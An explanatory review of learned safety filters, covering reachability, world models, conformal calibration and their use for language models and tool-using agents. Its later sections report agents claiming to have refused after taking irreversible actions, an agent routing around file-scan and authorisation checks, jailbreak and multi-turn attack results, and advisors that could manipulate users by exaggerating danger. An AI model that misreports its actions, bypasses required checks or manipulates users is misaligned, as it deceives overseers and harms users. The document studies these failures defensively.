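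Feng and colleagues found that a network's average error is only loosely related to how usable its learned boundary is. They trained networks for a simulated drone that moves up and down between a floor and a ceiling, where the true safe set covers 26.2% of the state space. They then measured how much of the space each network could certify as safe, allowing at most one unsafe state in a thousand. A network with a mean squared error of 0.41 could certify nothing, while one with an error of 0.23 certified 20.0%. Reducing the error about 25-fold, to 0.009, raised this only to 24.6%.

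Training usually penalises both kinds of error equally, but in the last stage Feng and colleagues made the penalty for false-safe errors about 100 times heavier. For a model racing car with seven state variables, this stage raised the certified share from 67% to 76%.

Givens and colleagues change the training objective. DeepReach trains the network to bring its discrepancy from the differential equation to zero. Their method trains it toward a discrepancy of at most −ε, which makes the value too low, and adds a second penalty to stop the network from classing everything as unsafe. They prove that the exact solution to this shifted problem is never above the true value and at most ε times the horizon below it. With ε = 0.1 and a horizon of one second, it is at most 0.1 too low. On four systems with 3 to 13 state variables, the method had fewer false-safe errors and collisions than two earlier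 methods, with only slightly more interventions.

A trained network only approximates that solution. If its discrepancy is at most δ everywhere, the value it outputs is too high by at most δ times the horizon, so the designer can raise the cut-off for "safe" by that amount. But testing a finite number of points gives only an estimate of δ.

Random sampling may miss the points where errors are dangerous. A safety value can have kinks, where its slope changes abruptly, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Kinks take up no volume, so random samples almost never land on them. According to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), a network that satisfies the equation everywhere except at kinks overestimates safety there.

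### Imagined futures that turn out too well

A latent safety filter learns from a world model's predictions, so it inherits the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training images never showed the car inside one of the two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the car jumped to a safe spot in the next predicted image. A filter trained on such predictions learns that entering the region is harmless.

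Like Dyna-SAuR, their method, UNISafe, steers the agent away from situations in which several networks disagree about what will happen next. Its measure of disagreement, u, leaves out the randomness that the networks themselves expect. The margin becomes

g = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's score, ε is the highest disagreement allowed and κ sets the scale.

They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

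| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter that ignores disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary latent filter, but it intervened about five times as often. The choice of ε also matters greatly. In a simulated car test where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, but raising ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

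The networks can also agree and all be wrong, as in the wet floor example. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead measure how wrong the predictions turn out to be. At each step:

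1. The filter encodes the new camera image and measures the distance between the result and the latent state that the world model predicted.
2. It sets a radius based on the distances so far, up to a fixed cap.
3. It searches the latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
4. It uses this lowest value to decide whether to accept the task policy's action.

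If the predicted state has a value of 0.5 but a state within the radius has a value of −0.2, the filter intervenes. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The radius adjusts so that the prediction error exceeds it in a chosen share of steps, which was 20% in the main experiments. Without the cap, the share over T steps is within 17/T of this target, whatever the data. It could be as high as 37% after 100 steps, but is at most 21.7% after 1,000. The cap weakens this guarantee, and with the real robot's settings there is a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than about 45% of steps over a long run. Both bounds apply to prediction errors, not to failures.

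The evidence for Cao and Bansal's filter is therefore mainly experimental. In 480 runs, a real robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, half of which had missed. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the filter rescued twice as many of the failed throws as the best of the other filters. In a simulated task with similar mismatches, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled because so many states counted as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it can't help if failure is already unavoidable by then.

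### When the agent cannot observe what matters

Sometimes the sensors don't show what the agent needs to know. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* distinguishes an estimation gap, where the agent can't tell whether it is failing now, from a prediction gap, where it can recognise a failure but can't predict it.

The researchers studied the estimation gap with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one, but left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials when it had only the ordinary camera.

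In one simulation, a vehicle heats up on a hot surface, but its camera images show the damage only after it has left. A safety filter trained on these images learned to keep the vehicle on the surface, where the images would never show a failure, and the vehicle overheated.

Overall accuracy can hide such a gap. A simple classifier using the ordinary images correctly judged whether the wax was too hot in 87% of cases. But most cases were safe, and when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, its accuracy was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimated that the ordinary images removed 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while the thermal images removed 80%.

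The researchers then trained a world model that received only ordinary images but had to predict thermal ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials but still timed the lift poorly, acting at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary.

To test the prediction gap, the researchers had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. The camera shows a spill but not whether the bottle is full. With the camera alone, the world model had given more than half of the 50 recorded spills a probability below 20%. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it did so for only one.

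### Conformal calibration, step by step

The researchers dealt with the prediction gap by changing the filter's threshold. Their method, conformal calibration, uses known failures to limit how often the filter will accept a new one:

1. Collect n failures. Here, n is the 50 movements that spilled rice.
2. For each one, record the spill probability that the world model predicted beforehand.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false-safe errors, α. The researchers chose 12%.
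4. Multiply α by n + 1 and round down. Here, 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, which gives 6.
5. Sort the predictions from lowest to highest and use the sixth as the threshold. The filter accepts a movement only if its predicted spill probability is below this number.

The guarantee comes from ranking the predictions. If a new spill comes from the same source as the 50 recorded ones, its prediction is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The filter accepts the spill only if its prediction is among the lowest six, which has a chance of 6/51, or 11.8%.

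The threshold was 0.02 with the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter let the arm spill rice 14% of the time, close to the chosen rate. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch let the arm pour in 60% of trials, while the camera-only filter let it pour in 18%. Calibration made the worse, camera-only model as safe as the one with touch, but its filter refused far more harmless movements.

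The limit applies to the share of spill-causing movements that the filter accepts, which differs from the share of accepted movements that cause a spill. Suppose one proposed movement in ten would cause a spill, and the filter accepts 12% of those and 60% of the harmless ones. About 2% of the accepted movements would then cause a spill. But the risk accumulates over repeated proposals. If a task policy proposes ten movements that would cause a spill, and the filter has an independent 12% chance of accepting each, the chance that it accepts at least one is 72%.

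Seo and colleagues set UNISafe's threshold ε by conformal calibration on familiar situations, because they have no examples of unfamiliar ones. Their guarantee therefore limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar danger.

### When behaviour changes after calibration

The argument about ranks assumes that the old and new failures are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is reasonable if the same task policy keeps pouring from the same kinds of bottle, but much less so if the policy is still learning. Suppose the policy earns a reward for every completed pour. It earns nothing for movements that the filter rejects, so it shifts towards those that the filter accepts, including spills to which the world model assigns a low probability. Such spills made up about 12% of the calibration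 set, but they could make up most of the new failures.

The filter also changes the agent's behaviour. Cao and Bansal warn that recovery actions can break the assumption if the calibration set doesn't include any such actions. The designer can recalibrate after every change, but this requires new failures. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 new failures and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999, because with fewer the fourth step rounds down to zero.

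### When safe and unsafe cases look alike

Calibration can limit false-safe errors for any latent representation, but the filter may have to refuse many safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proposes a way to measure this problem. It groups recorded cases into cells with similar latent states and actions, then calculates the overlap, which is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a hazard. A hazard is an action that leads to failure even if the fallback policy takes over afterwards.

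Suppose there are 1,000 safe cases, and 150 of them share cells with hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse a hazard only by refusing everything in its cell. To refuse every recorded hazard, it must also refuse at least those 150 safe cases, or 15% of all the safe cases. It refuses no other safe cases if it refuses only the cells that contain hazards.

The overlap depends on cell size, because a single hazard in a large cell makes every safe case there count as overlap. A trained classifier may refuse fewer than 15%, because it can separate cases within a cell if their latent states or actions differ.

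The researchers compared the three ways of adding failure labels described earlier. In their simulation, a planner pushed a ball through a maze with one randomly placed block. They calibrated each filter to accept 2% of hazards.

| Where the failure labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
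| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder did best because it kept track of the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first filter distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs, the second in 10%, and the third in 86%. The block was visible in the images, but the first world model's encoder had discarded it.

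All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the first accepted 15% of those caused by the block. Its overall rate stayed low because most hazards involved walls, which it handled well. The guarantee covers only the average, so a filter can meet its limit and still miss nearly all hazards of a rare kind.

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. The results come from one maze and one world model. The researchers calibrated the filters on random actions and have not yet extended the guarantee to the actions a planner proposes.

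### What verification can certify

Calibration limits how often a filter makes false-safe errors, whereas formal verification aims to prove that there are none. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, check two conditions for every state in a region. In the signs used here, they are:

- If the network gives a state a value of at least zero, that state has not failed.
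- If the fallback policy then acts for one step, the value of the next state is also at least zero.

Together, the conditions mean the fallback policy can keep the system safe forever, because each step leads to another state where both apply. A solver tries to prove the conditions hold everywhere. If it finds a state that violates one, the network trains on that state and the solver tries again.

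| System | State variables | Share of safe states certified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 2 minutes |
| Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 95% | 21 minutes |
| Model racing car | 4 | 62% | 29 minutes |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45% | 33 minutes |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 29 minutes |

"Safe" here means that the fallback policy avoids failure for 100 steps, so a better policy might avoid failure when starting from other states too. The networks were small, with two layers of 32 units each. The largest system had six state variables, which is also about as many as the grid method can handle.

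The proof also applies only to a model of the system. For the racing car, the model assumes that the free space on either side stays the same. In a more realistic simulator with delayed steering and other disturbances, the fallback policy alone crashed in four of five runs. The complete filter avoided crashing in all five, but it also braked whenever the car was about to leave the certified set, and the proof doesn't cover that braking.

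For larger systems, researchers rely on sampling. Feng and colleagues simulate the learned policy from random states and raise the cut-off for "safe" until, with near certainty, at most 0.1% of the states above it lead to failure. This certified 76% of the state space for a racing car with seven variables and 94% for a drone with 13. For their 40-variable system, they recovered 97% of the true set, which they knew because the system splits into smaller parts. In 30 simulated drives, the racing car always crashed without the filter and never crashed with it.

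This check requires known equations of motion and does not account for disturbances. The 0.1% limit assumes that states are drawn evenly from the certified set. The misclassified states are likely to lie near the boundary, where an agent trying to finish quickly spends much of its time, so the agent may encounter them more than 0.1% of the time.

Filters that work from camera images have weaker guarantees, because nobody has exact equations for how the images will change. Seo and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the complete filter, which also depends on a learned safety value and a learned fallback policy.

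## Applying the idea to language models and AI agents

Something a chatbot writes now can make harm unavoidable later. In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac give the example of a child who is home alone and asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to pour the kernels into a bowl, cover it with a plate and put it in the microwave. A filter that checks each message for dangerous content will let these instructions through, but if the child picks a metal bowl, a fire may start. The chatbot can prevent this only until the child closes the conversation.

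Bajcsy and Fisac therefore treat the exchange as a game over time, with the person in the role of the worst-case disturbance:

V(z) = max over the AI's policies of [ min over the person's behaviour and over t ≥ 0 of g(zₜ) ]

Here z is the latent state, which summarises the conversation and anything else the AI has observed. The designer has to decide which human behaviour the safety guarantee should cover. If it covers anything a person might do, hardly any advice about microwaves is safe, because the child might microwave a metal bowl despite a clear warning. If the designer assumes that people heed clear warnings, the chatbot can help, but the guarantee no longer covers a child who ignores them.

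The table shows how the notions carry over.

| Notion | Braking car | Shopping agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Cart, budget and time left | Conversation so far and the person's situation |
| Action | Braking | A click | A message |
| Disturbance | Weak brakes | A price change | What the person does next |
| Margin | Metres to the wall | Budget minus cart total | Often a classifier's score |
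| Fallback | Full braking | Removing the dearest items | A warning or correction |

*Human-AI Safety* proves that a safety filter works here as it does for a robot. If the fallback policy can keep the AI safe at the start, the filter correctly predicts whether that policy will succeed, and the person stays within the assumed limits, the AI never enters a state that it recognises as a failure. The worst-case reasoning has a gap, though, because the paper's recursion takes the worst of the person's possible actions but averages over what the AI might observe next. The average can therefore hide a rare disaster. The paper is also a research plan and doesn't test a filter.

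### ReGuard: a filter that reads text

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built such a filter in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025). They made the filter, called ReGuard, by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. ReGuard reads a text description of the situation, but it learns from outcomes in a simulator, such as the distance to an obstacle, rather than from anyone's judgement of the text.

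A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. ReGuard treats these scores as the safety values Q and learns them with the discounted safety Bellman equation. Each token counts as an action, but the margin changes only when the answer is complete and takes effect. The discount factor is therefore 1 within an answer and 0.99 from one answer to the next.

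Researchers who train language models with rewards usually add a penalty for straying from the original model's wording, because otherwise the model may start to produce gibberish. Pandya and colleagues left this penalty out because it would have shifted the values so that their sign no longer separated safe from unsafe. Instead, they restricted ReGuard to tokens that were likely under the original model.

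In the first test, a simulated car drives at constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step the model receives the car's position, heading and distances, then answers a multiple-choice question about whether to steer left, go straight or steer right, with no option to brake. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road boundary. Training uses the reach-avoid version of the equation because the car also has to reach the far end.

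| What steers the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the policy with access to the true state, although ReGuard had only a description in words. The third row shows that success depends heavily on the source of the training signal. When the judging model was given the action that the policy in the first row would have chosen, training on its judgements raised the success rate from 44.4% to 81.9%. Without that information, the judging model couldn't identify which actions would lead to failure.

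ReGuard did all the steering in this test, so the 77.3% measures its fallback policy. It was less good at judging proposed actions, which a filter must do. It accepted 99% of the safe ones, but it also accepted 44% of those after which its own fallback policy went on to fail (a true-negative rate of 0.56). These false-safe errors must come from the network, which overestimated how well the fallback policy could recover. Discounting can't explain them, because in the reach-avoid equation it makes the estimates more cautious.

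The second test uses a simulated shopping site. The agent has to get the cart under a budget of $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. The margin is the budget minus the cart total. It may be negative at first, so only the total at checkout counts.

Removing an item always lowers the cart's total, but it can also make failure unavoidable. Suppose the cart holds ten items costing $20, $18, $16, $14, $12, $11, $10, $10, $9 and $8. Removing the five most expensive items leaves $48, so the best final margin is $2. If the agent removes the $8 item first, it can remove only four others, so the lowest total it can reach is $52 and the best final margin falls to −$2.

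ReGuard stayed within the budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also stayed within it for seven, without any special training. A difference of two carts out of eight is weak evidence that ReGuard's training helped. GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable model can already find the safe strategy for a familiar task like this.

In the third test, the language model advises a driver played by another language model. The researchers included the correct steering choice in the prompt, so this tested persuasion rather than judgement. Some of the simulated drivers followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise chose a different action. When ReGuard intervened only if it judged the driver's intended action unsafe, the success rate rose from 26% to 42% for these drivers and from 45% to 64% for the others. It intervened in well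 over half of all steps. The margin measures only distance to obstacles and road boundaries, so it does not discourage ReGuard from exaggerating the danger. *Human-AI Safety* warns that people could use such methods to build systems that manipulate their users.

### Refusal and recovery

Most guardrails for language models block outputs that look unsafe without offering an alternative. This works when doing nothing is safe. Refusing to give instructions for a weapon, for example, leaves the world as it was. But a car moving at constant speed keeps moving if its driver does nothing, and a shopping cart that is already over budget stays over budget if the agent refuses to click.

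Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail that detects unsafe outputs but has no fallback policy. Their version learned to predict whether the next action would immediately cause a crash, and it responded by stopping the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped before the car could hit anything, and it didn't raise the agents' success rate. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents without retraining for each one, although only the smallest agent used the model that ReGuard was built from.

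The researchers then gave LlamaGuard a fallback policy that reached the goal in 82% of runs when it steered from the start. This barely helped, because LlamaGuard raised the alarm only when a crash was one step away, too late for even a good policy to do much. A monitor therefore has to suit its fallback policy, raising the alarm early enough for that policy to work.

Agents that use software can also refuse too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Recovering from a failure can also be unsafe. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that has to scan a file and check its authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may complete the task with another upload tool that skips the checks. The fallback policy therefore has to satisfy the same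 constraints as the task policy.

### Forecasting where a sentence is going

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the idea to the text a language model generates. Its method, BRT-Align, treats a response as a path through latent states, with one step per token. Each state is the vector that the model's 20th layer produces for the latest token.

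The margin comes from a classifier that estimates the probability, c, that the text so far is offensive:

g = 0.5 − c

A probability of 0.9 gives a margin of −0.4. The safety value is the smallest margin over the rest of the response. A small network is trained with the discounted recursion to predict this value. In a simpler version, the network learns to predict only the margin of the finished response.

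The researchers tested both the recursive version and the simpler one on five open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Llama2-7b, Ministral-8B, Falcon-7B and gpt-oss-20b. On Llama2-7b, the recursive version recognised 98% of the responses that would become offensive and 75% of those that would not. The simpler version recognised 96% and 84%. Two earlier methods were useless as monitors here, since one flagged almost everything and the other almost nothing. The recursive version also flagged responses earlier than the simpler one. Depending on the model, its average was between the 7th and 12th token, compared with the 10th to 29th for the simpler version.

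Most of the monitor's alarms could still be false. On one of the test sets, about one in seven of Llama2-7b's responses was offensive, so 700 responses would include about 100 offensive ones and 600 harmless ones. At the rates above, the monitor would flag 98 of the offensive responses and 150 of the harmless ones, and about 60% of its alarms would be false.

BRT-Align can also steer the model's responses. When the predicted value falls below a threshold, it tries small random changes to the latent state and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. The recursive version made 54% (Falcon-7B) to 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of otherwise offensive responses inoffensive. The better of the two earlier methods did so for 30% to 48%, depending on the model.

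Karnik and Bansal's network learns what happens if the model always picks its most likely next token and nobody intervenes. This is the value of one particular policy, like that of the car that always brakes at half strength. A negative value therefore predicts harm under that policy, but it doesn't show that harm is inevitable, although Karnik and Bansal describe it that way. In the steering results, most of the offensive endings turned out to be avoidable.

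If the only failure is writing something offensive, a language model that has not yet done so can almost always avoid failure, because it can end its response at any token. The true safety value then equals the current margin, and the unavoidable-failure region contains only states where the model has already failed. Forecasting failure is still useful, since a response that changes direction early reads better than one that breaks off halfway. But the distinction between "has not failed" and "can still avoid failure" matters much more for an agent whose actions continue to have effects after it stops.

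### Barriers inside the model

A control barrier function corrects an agent gradually as it approaches the boundary. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers on a language model's hidden states (its internal vectors) and uses their scores as barrier functions. If a score is negative, the method makes the smallest change that moves the hidden state back towards the safe side at a chosen rate.

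The margin usually fails as a barrier function for a car, because a fast car can have a large margin and still be unable to stop in time. Tran and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that they can push the hidden state in any direction at every token, so it has no momentum. They assume this only for one small step at a time. Words the model has already written still influence what comes next, and changing the current hidden state can't remove them.

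They tested the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with and without the barrier. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
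| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

The classifiers were trained on examples of the nine standard attacks, but not on the harmful requests used in the test. They were not trained on any examples of the adaptive attack, and the results against it varied much more. On Qwen2-1.5B, making the correction a hundred times stronger cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 29% to 77%.

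Tran and colleagues say that their method preserves the models' usefulness, which is roughly true for three of the four. The fourth, Qwen2-1.5B, solved 25% of a set of school mathematics problems without the barrier and only 13% with it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the hidden states and not the text, and holds only if the learned barrier captures what people mean by "safe".

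### Conversations of many turns

A model can behave safely in each separate exchange and still drift into harm over a conversation. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes a model that responded safely to a request made in one message, but moved step by step from neutral advice to an unsafe plan when the same request was spread over four messages. After training on whole conversations, the model kept refusing the harmful details and offered defensive alternatives, which is a form of recovery.

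*TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, describes an existing defence called NBF-LLM. NBF-LLM learns a barrier function over a summary of the whole dialogue and filters any turn that it predicts will take the conversation into the unsafe region. Its training dialogues came from attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so it may not recognise newer attack strategies.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as the distance to an unsafe region in a space of conversation summaries. Small risks add up over a conversation. If each turn has at least a 95% chance of being safe, regardless of what came before, the chance that all ten turns are safe is at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 20 turns, the guarantee falls to about 36%.

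They try to improve on this by looking at how much of the margin survives each turn. Let β be the guaranteed probability that a turn is safe and also preserves a given share of the margin. They show that k turns are then safe with a probability of at least βᵏ, and they present this as better when β is higher than the guaranteed probability that a turn is safe. By their own definitions, β can't be higher, because any turn that meets both conditions is also a safe turn.

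The certificate covers only small changes to a message, such as five altered characters, so it doesn't cover a person who patiently leads the model towards a harmful request in ordinary language. The six tested models did better against such attacks than the certified figures, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that result.

Newer models have surpassed nearly all the models in these experiments, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gpt-oss-20b and the Llama, Qwen2, Gemma 2, Ministral and Falcon models. The failure rates of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the driving test are therefore weak evidence of what an unassisted model can do now. The problem ReGuard addresses doesn't depend on the model, because even a better driver needs to act before it is too late.

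### Agents that use tools

An agent that operates a computer can cause delayed harm with a step that looks sensible. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) observed an agent change the whole system's version of Python while setting up a programming project. This solved the immediate problem but broke other software that relied on the old version, and repairing it could have required reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checked only the current step would probably have allowed the change.

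SafePred uses a language model to predict what a proposed action will do now and how it may affect the rest of the task, including whether it will create an obstacle that the agent can't undo. If the predicted outcome would break a written policy, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan. SafePred scored at least 97.6% for safety on two benchmarks. *SafeMCP* (2026) restricts which tools the agent can use. It predicts the state after each tool call, then removes the tools that could cause irreversible harm from that state, so the agent can continue with the others. The remaining tools resemble a set of permitted actions, but both methods rely on a model's forecast and neither learns a safety value.

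In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such forecasts can be trusted. They used more recent models than the other studies and compared agents with no forecasts, agents that could ask for forecasts, and agents whose actions the forecasts could block. The table shows scores out of 100 on digital office tasks.

| Model | Safety: none / optional / blocking | Task completion: none / optional / blocking |
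|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77 / 73 / 85 | 84 / 84 / 82 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 70 / 70 / 72 | 88 / 88 / 88 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64 / 63 / 75 | 86 / 84 / 77 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73 / 75 / 78 | 90 / 83 / 85 |

Blocking improved safety for all four models here, though it used about six times as many tokens. Results were mixed on simulated household tasks, where the share of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

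It isn't clear that the forecasts caused the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the forecasts given to Qwen3.5-27B, its safety score rose to 90, but its task completion fell to 14. An agent that can hardly do anything rarely breaks a rule, which is also why LlamaGuard's low failure rate in the driving test was misleading. We can learn little from a safety score unless we also know how much the agent got done.

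### No simulator to trust

ReGuard could learn by crashing repeatedly because its simulator detected every crash correctly. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for AI agents have no such simulator. Nobody can replay a negotiation a hundred thousand times to find out which sentence made it fail, or reliably simulate how a company's staff will react to an email.

Language models can replace the simulator, but Zhao and colleagues found that they often miss risks, especially those several steps away. This matters because a safety value depends on distant failures. Overall accuracy hides the problem because most steps are harmless, so a model that predicts "no risk" is usually right.

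For some software, an agent can try an action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 85 for safety, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Some violations still occurred later in the task. A sandbox check of one action shows its immediate result but not whether the agent can, or will, stay safe afterwards. To estimate a safety value, the sandbox would also have to run the fallback policy, as some robot filters do in simulation. This seems feasible when the agent is working on a file system, which is easy to copy, but not when it is dealing with a customer.

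### Margins that are themselves guesses

The shopping agent's margin is exact because it is the budget minus the cart total. BRT-Align gets its margin from a classifier trained on tweets. That classifier doesn't measure misinformation or bad medical advice, and it can misjudge offensiveness too. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guardrail for tool calls, found that some existing guard models block too many safe actions and others miss too many unsafe ones.

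Steering makes such errors matter more, because it searches for text that the classifier rates as safe. In one of Karnik and Bansal's examples, the model continues a prompt about imagining how you would feel. Without steering, it writes a violent scene. When steered, it writes about how you would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm, which is inoffensive but makes little sense. The researchers also used the same classifier to define the margin and to score the results, so text that it wrongly rated as safe counted as a success. A fairer test would use human judges or a different classifier.

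The failure set is also fixed when training ends. Pandya and colleagues say that their guardrails can't yet adapt to the needs of different people. Tabbara and colleagues built a robot filter to follow written instructions, and this approach could help, but it isn't reliable yet.

### Harms that the text does not show

Some failures don't affect anything the AI can observe. Two children can have the same conversation with a chatbot about popcorn, one with a glass bowl and the other with a metal one. The chatbot is in the same latent state both times, so it can't tell the two situations apart, just as an ordinary camera can't show whether a pan is hot. *Human-AI Safety* gives another example, a chatbot that makes a racist remark and can't tell how it has affected the reader. If the reader leaves without replying, the record looks like that of a successful conversation.

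A cautious chatbot assumes the worst situation that fits the text. For the popcorn, this adds one sentence about the bowl. For a question about medicine doses, the worst case may be someone who intends to overdose, and a chatbot that always assumes this will be useless to nurses. Asking a question first may separate the two cases, but the chatbot can't check whether the answer is true.
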